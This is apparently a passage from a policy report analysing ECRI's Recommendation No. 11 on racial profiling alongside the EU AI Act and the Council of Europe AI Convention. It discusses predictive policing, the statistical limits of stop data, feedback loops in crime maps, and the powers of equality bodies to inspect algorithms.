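ECRI organised the seminar, but these recommendations are not ECRI policy. In its annual report, ECRI attributes the panel's views to the participants. The summary of the panel does not refer to Recommendation No. 11, even though racial profiling was in the panel's title.

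The speakers instead spent much of their time on newer law. They welcomed equality bodies' powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act to obtain documents on some systems, but worried about exceptions in the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

### The EU's ban on predicting offences

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a 2024 regulation that binds all 27 EU member states. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and it need not involve ethnicity.

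An exception covers systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

This is close to ECRI's reasonable suspicion standard. The EU's legislators use the words "reasonable suspicion" in the recital that explains the ban, and they say that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. Their examples of characteristics that cannot support a prediction on their own include nationality, place of residence and type of car. Nationality and type of car were among the known or likely criteria in Roermond.

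It is uncertain whether the ban would have stopped the Roermond project if it had been in force. The police could have argued that they scored cars rather than people, but this is not very convincing because the purpose was to find offenders inside the cars. They would have had a better argument if the software also used a link between the car and a recorded crime, because the score would then not have been based solely on a profile. The Act may not have applied at all if officers wrote every criterion and points value themselves. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, a limit that ECRI's definition does not have.

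The ban in Article 5 covers predictions about a person, so most place-based forecasting falls outside it. Amsterdam's burglary maps would remain lawful under Article 5, although general discrimination law would still apply to them. Recommendation No. 11 is broader and applies to such maps, at least when police use them to watch the people in an area or choose whom to stop.

The Durham custody tool, HART, would be a harder case if a police force in the EU used it. Past convictions are verifiable facts, but HART used them to predict future crimes, not to help officers assess someone's part in a crime that had already happened. This suggests that the exception would not apply and that the score was only profiling. But the Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that police use to assess past criminal behaviour, so the legislators must have expected some of these to be lawful. A court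 would have to decide which uses are allowed.

The ban also has a different purpose from ECRI's definition. Article 5 would prohibit a score based only on a personality test even if it treated every ethnic group alike, though such a score would not on its own be racial profiling. The ban might not cover a score that combined nationality with one relevant police report, but ECRI would still ask for an objective and reasonable justification.

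The Act has much more force, though. It applies to software companies as well as police, and authorities can impose heavy fines for prohibited practices, although each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. A government that ignores ECRI risks only criticism in the next country report.

### The duties for high-risk systems

Person-based tools not covered by the ban usually fall into the Act's high-risk category. This category includes systems that assess the risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, and systems that profile people during criminal investigations. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, examine training data for possible bias, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before first using such a system, a police force must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to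 affect and how it could harm them.

These duties would address several of the problems in Roermond, including the police's poor records. But the assessment does not have to show that a tool is proportionate in ECRI's sense. The seminar panel also wanted an automatic ban on deployment when an assessment finds a risk of discrimination, which the Act does not impose. Crime maps probably fall outside this category too, because the listed police uses concern people or groups, not places.

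The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for police systems. Until then, a risk score that narrowly avoids the ban does not have to meet them.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. States outside the EU can join it, so it could cover all of ECRI's 46 member states, but it binds only those that ratify it. It applies to public authorities that use AI, including police. Governments must take measures to ensure that AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. They must also assess and reduce risks to human rights, provide remedies, and consider whether some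 uses need a moratorium or a ban.

These obligations are binding but very general. The Convention does not mention racial profiling or predictive policing, and it lets each government choose its own measures. Recommendation No. 11 is much more specific about what police law should contain, but it is not binding. A 2026 Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI adds further non-binding guidance.

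The Convention's most important limit for policing is that a government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the Convention still covers ordinary law enforcement unless national security is at stake. It would therefore apply to a burglary forecast, but perhaps not to a score used to identify terrorist suspects.

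Speakers at the 2025 seminar objected to exceptions for national security and migration policy. The treaty has no separate exemption for migration, so the concern about migration depends on governments treating border control as a matter of national security. This is plausible, since the speakers also described a growing political emphasis on national security and migration.

The EU's Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The exclusion matters because profiling was still linked to action against terrorism or extremism in some countries, according to ECRI's annual report for 2024. Recommendation No. 11 has no national security exemption, and its definition of police includes intelligence services. But if a government ignored the Recommendation when scoring terrorist suspects, anyone affected would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human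 Rights.

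## Would the monitoring that ECRI asks for expose a discriminatory algorithm?

The monitoring that ECRI asks for would probably expose a discriminatory algorithm only in part. If police collected the data, the figures would show whether they stopped one group more than others and whether those stops led to fewer convictions. The figures would not show whether software was responsible, and they might not reveal the effect of a crime map at all. France and the Netherlands lack even these figures, because their police do not have to record every identity check.

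### What ECRI asks states to collect

In paragraph 2 of Recommendation No. 11, ECRI asks states to research racial profiling and to monitor police work for signs of it. This includes collecting equality data, which is broken down by grounds such as ethnic origin, language, religion and nationality. In 2007 the vast majority of member states had no such data on policing, and ECRI thought this allowed profiling to continue unhindered.

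In paragraph 42, ECRI asks police to record identity checks, vehicle inspections, personal searches, home searches and raids. It also wants figures on the resulting prosecutions and convictions, so that researchers can compare the ratio of checks to convictions for minorities and for everyone else. To judge whether police stop a minority too often, researchers also need a benchmark. ECRI suggests, for example, measuring who was in the area at the time of the stops, since the people on a shopping street at noon may differ a lot from those who live nearby.

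This list leaves out data mining, which ECRI's definition of profiling covers. The list is not exhaustive, so a government could add it. But a government that collected only the listed items would have data on what officers did, with no record of what the software did beforehand.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 10,000 people pass through a city centre in one day, and 2,000 of them belong to a minority. Police stop 500 people.

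| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Stopped | 200 (10% of those present) | 300 (3.75% of those present) |
| Convicted | 10 (5% of those stopped) | 30 (10% of those stopped) |

Minority members account for 40% of the stops but only 20% of the people present, so police stop them at 2.67 times the rate of everyone else. The disparity would disappear if an analyst instead used as the benchmark a census in which minority members made up 40% of residents.

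The last row gives the hit rate, the share of checks that lead to a defined result, here a conviction. It is half as high for the minority. The natural reading is that officers stop minority members on weaker grounds, so more of those stops achieve nothing, which would count against the police under ECRI's effectiveness criterion.

The natural reading can be wrong, though. Suppose officers stop anyone with at least a 4% chance of a conviction. Of the 200 minority members they stop, 175 have a 4% chance and 25 have a 12% chance, which gives 7 + 3 = 10 convictions. Of the 300 others, 75 have a 4% chance and 225 have a 12% chance, which gives 3 + 27 = 30. The hit rates are 5% and 10%, as in the table, even though the officers had no double standard. The rates differ because a larger share of the others stopped were well above the threshold.

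A double standard can also produce equal hit rates. Suppose officers stop minority members who have at least a 4% chance of being convicted, but stop other people only if the chance is at least 8%. If they stop 200 minority members, half with a 4% chance and half with a 12% chance, there will be 16 convictions. If they stop 300 other people, all with an 8% chance, there will be 24. Both hit rates are 8%, so the test doesn't detect the double standard. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the weakest grounds on which officers will stop someone, and a hit rate measures only the average stop.

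Convictions are also a poor measure of whether a stop was justified, because they depend on what police and prosecutors do after the stop. If officers let most people off with a warning for carrying cannabis but charge minority members, the minority's hit rate rises and stops of minority members look more justified. A conviction for insulting an officer during a groundless stop could also count as a hit. ECRI does not discuss these limits. A gap as wide as the one in the table is a good reason to demand an explanation from the police, but it does not prove discrimination.

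### Finding the source of the disparity

Suppose the police in this example used a risk score, much as in Roermond, where software flagged cars and officers then decided which to stop. At least two explanations fit the same table.

- The software flagged 400 minority members and 600 others, and officers stopped half of each group. The software flagged 20% of the minority and 7.5% of everyone else, so the whole disparity came from the software.
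- The software flagged 250 minority members and 1,000 others, which is 12.5% of each group. Officers then stopped 200 of the 250 but only 300 of the 1,000, so the whole disparity came from the officers.

If the software is at fault, the police should repair or withdraw it, but changing it will achieve nothing if the officers are at fault. The police cannot tell which is at fault from stop data, because the data omit people whom the software flagged but officers did not stop. They would have to keep every score, including those that did not lead to a stop, and link each one to any stop and its outcome. They would also need to record which version of the software produced each score, because a developer may change the weights.

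A comparison of this kind has worked outside policing. In its report on the Netherlands, ECRI (2026) describes a scoring system that the Dutch student finance agency used to look for abuse of grants. Students with a migration background were more likely to be labelled "high risk" and investigated. In 2024 outside researchers reported that the system discriminated, and the government then apologised. The researchers had looked at whom the system selected. They could not have told the system's choices from the staff's using only a record of the investigations.

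Linked records would also let an analyst compare people with the same score. If minority members who score 8 have committed fewer offences than others who score 8, the score probably overstates their risk. But the police learn outcomes mainly for people they stop, so the analyst would know little about everyone else. The usual remedy is to check a small random sample of people regardless of score. ECRI's reasonable suspicion standard, which guards against arbitrary stops, rules this out and so makes the software harder to test.

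### Crime maps and feedback loops

ECRI's benchmark can hide disparities when police use place-based forecasts. In another invented example, a city has two districts of 10,000 people each. Minority members make up 80% of one and 20% of the other. Police use a crime map and send most patrols to the first district. Officers stop 9% of each group there and 1% of each group in the second district. An analyst who compares stops with the people present in each district finds no disparity in either. Across the city, however, police have stopped 7.4% of minority members and 2.6% of everyone else. ECRI gives its local benchmark only as an example, so a government can make both comparisons, and it would need both.

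The first district may have more crime, as the map indicates. But police records are weak evidence of this because of the feedback loop Zuiderveen Borgesius described, in which patrols produce the records that direct later patrols.

In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated this feedback loop using artificial data for a fictitious city. In the simpler simulation, two districts had the same true crime rate, but one began with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When a basic probability model allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80 indefinitely. When FRA used a simple machine learning model called naive Bayes, the district that began with 80% of the patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks.

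Starting the two districts equal did not prevent this. FRA ran that version ten times, and the model amplified random noise until it sent every patrol to one district in five runs and to the other district in the remaining five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

In a larger simulation, FRA used 25 areas with identical true crime rates and a model that uses mathematics from earthquake forecasting. Five areas started with 50% more recorded crime than the rest. Over a year of daily predictions, the forecasts rose for those five and fell for the others. Even when the historical records matched the true crime rates, the model came to overestimate crime in the top areas.

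These results show that a loop can form, but they do not measure how often one does. The simulations included no human commanders to question a forecast and assumed that patrols deterred no crime. FRA also found that mathematical limits on extreme predictions weakened the loops somewhat, as did equal reporting of crime by residents, since their reports do not depend on where the police are. Correcting the historical data alone did not seem very effective.

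*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol, a well-known forecasting model, with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where recorded crime is densest. The eight simulated settings varied in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported any crimes.

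Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in average police share in five of the eight settings, but Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. By one of their own measures, however, a hot spots method drifted fastest in most settings. In some cases the bias ran towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. Their simulation treats recorded crimes as the real ones, so any bias in Baltimore's records also affects their measurements. Still, a police force cannot assume that it knows which way its system will err, or that abandoning the software would remove the problem.

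The data in paragraph 42 would do little to reveal a feedback loop like FRA's. FRA's two districts had the same amount of crime, so a stop in either could be about equally likely to uncover an offence, and the hit rates would match. An analyst would need to compare patrols with a measure of crime that does not come from the police. The obvious source is victim surveys, which ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered and whether they reported them. ECRI does not mention these surveys in this context, and few are likely to be large enough to check each square of a map.

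### What governments have done

In 2022 ECRI asked France, as a priority, to introduce an effective system for recording identity checks. France answered that it had other safeguards, including identification numbers on officers' uniforms and body cameras for tense encounters. It thought giving people receipts would be difficult and could be counterproductive. A 2023 report by the head of the police inspectorate suggested a tick-box in the files that officers consult during a check. But ECRI (2025) concluded that France had not implemented the recommendation.

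As a result, nobody knows how many checks French police carry out. The Court of Auditors roughly estimated 47 million in 2021. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2023 that discriminatory checks were not confined to isolated cases, and noted that without records it could not determine the number of checks or the reasons for them. Even the tick-box would count checks without showing whom the police had checked. ECRI's request to France does not mention ethnicity, so it is more modest than what ECRI asked of all governments in 2007.

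Germany resisted an even smaller request. In 2020 ECRI asked the federal and state police to commission a study of racial profiling and take part in it. According to PBS's *German government split over police racial profiling study*, the Interior Ministry first agreed to the study and then backed away. Its spokesman said profiling was not permitted and did not happen, although the study was meant to examine whether it did. The justice minister supported the study. Germany later pointed to two other research projects, but ECRI (2022) found that neither referred explicitly to racial profiling and that the most relevant part covered police checks only in Frankfurt and Berlin. ECRI concluded that Germany had not yet implemented the recommendation.

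ECRI asked the Netherlands for a similar study in 2019, according to its secretariat's factsheet. Dutch police and border police changed their policies in 2024 so that race, ethnicity and origin can no longer be factors in proactive checks. The rule is welcome, but without records it is hard to tell whether officers follow it. In a 2023 survey, 35% of people with a Moroccan background suspected that their origin or skin colour had played a role in police checks. In March 2026 ECRI asked the Dutch government to record identity checks and searches as a priority, citing Recommendation No. 11.

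ECRI usually does not discuss risk scores. The same report does, but only those used by public bodies other than the police. It discusses the student grants system and a tax agency system that used nationality as a risk factor in detecting childcare benefit fraud. It asks for transparency, human oversight and effective remedies when authorities use algorithms. Within a few paragraphs of this advice, ECRI asks the police to record stops, but not to record whether software prompted them.

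### The dispute over equality data

Some objections to recording ethnicity are serious. A police database of who belongs to which minority could leak, and a later government could misuse it. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands found Jews by using population registers that recorded religion. France also objects in principle, because its constitution promises equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. The UN Human Rights Committee has regretted that France's sixth report to it lacked the statistics needed to fully assess the position of minorities.

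ECRI responds with safeguards under which authorities should keep the data confidential, obtain informed consent, let people identify themselves voluntarily, and involve civil society organisations. In its conclusions on France, ECRI added that authorities must use the data solely to prevent and combat discrimination. ECRI also argues that police benefit from collecting data, since figures that show no profiling can restore confidence. This argument is weakened because the figures may show no profiling only because the analyst chose the wrong benchmark.

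The safeguards address much of the objection about misuse, but they do not suit street stops very well. Someone facing a police officer may not feel free to refuse consent, and those who trust the police least may be the most likely to refuse, which would distort the figures. Self-identification can also fail to record how officers saw the person. ECRI's definition covers a man whom officers wrongly take for a Muslim, but the form would list him as a non-Muslim. Police could record the officer's perception as well, but the person stopped would not choose that answer.

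Monitoring an algorithm poses a further difficulty because people who are flagged but never stopped do not know they were flagged, so they cannot report their ethnicity. A national statistics office could match the flags with its own ethnicity data and publish only totals, without giving the police anyone's ethnicity. This would protect privacy fairly well, but the people flagged would not have given informed consent in the ordinary sense, and it would not work in a country that has no such data.

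Anonymous surveys avoid most of these problems. In a 2019 survey by FRA, 22% of people in the EU who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority said that police had stopped them in the previous year, compared with 13% of other people. But a survey cannot link a stop to an algorithm's score, because people who are stopped rarely know that a score exists.

### Who can inspect the system

An inspector with access to the software can test it directly instead of inferring its behaviour from stops. In paragraph 39, ECRI proposes policy audits for profiling that comes from an institution's practices. After credible reports of profiling, a suitable authority would review the police service's policies, training, "operational protocols or other factors". This wording is broad enough to include software. But the audit depends on those reports, and people who do not know that a computer has scored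 them are unlikely to report it.

ECRI also wants every country to have a body, independent of police and prosecutors, that investigates complaints of racial discrimination by police. It could be an ombudsman or an equality body. Under paragraph 59, it should be able to demand documents "and other elements", copy them and question people. A body with these powers could probably obtain a model's weights, which Dutch police kept secret in Roermond. But ECRI does not say whether the body could demand them from a private supplier or run the model on test cases.

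The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), on equality and AI, fills some of these gaps. It says governments should require suppliers and users of AI systems to document them and to tell the authorities about the decision criteria and training data. Governments should also contribute to public registers of systems that significantly affect human rights, or at least consider creating them. The recommendation encourages discrimination audits and a review of the laws on equality data. The most useful power would be a right for equality bodies to test systems, but the recommendation says only that states "should consider" granting it. The recommendation is not binding, and states need not apply it to activities that directly concern national security.

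The Dutch experience suggests that algorithm registers need to be mandatory. The Netherlands launched its register in 2022, and by June 2025 it contained 965 algorithms, but its use was still not mandatory when ECRI visited in 2024. That year the Dutch Court of Audit found that government agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems and had an incentive to play risks down.

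The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does create a binding power. Under Article 77, as it stood before the amendments of July 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand any documentation the Act required for a high-risk system, if they needed it for their work (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025, *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*). If the documents did not show whether discrimination had occurred, the bodies could ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test.

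An equality body has these powers only if its government has put it on an official list. The powers cover only high-risk systems, which probably excludes crime maps. The duties for high-risk police systems have been postponed to December 2027, so a police force may have little of the relevant documentation to hand over before then.

An equality body must also know that a system exists before it can ask about it. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, but police systems are registered in a section closed to the public. Unlike other public authorities, police forces do not have to register a summary of their fundamental rights assessments. Shrishak and Pénicaud say it is unclear how much of the closed section equality bodies can see, and advise them to press for access in national law.
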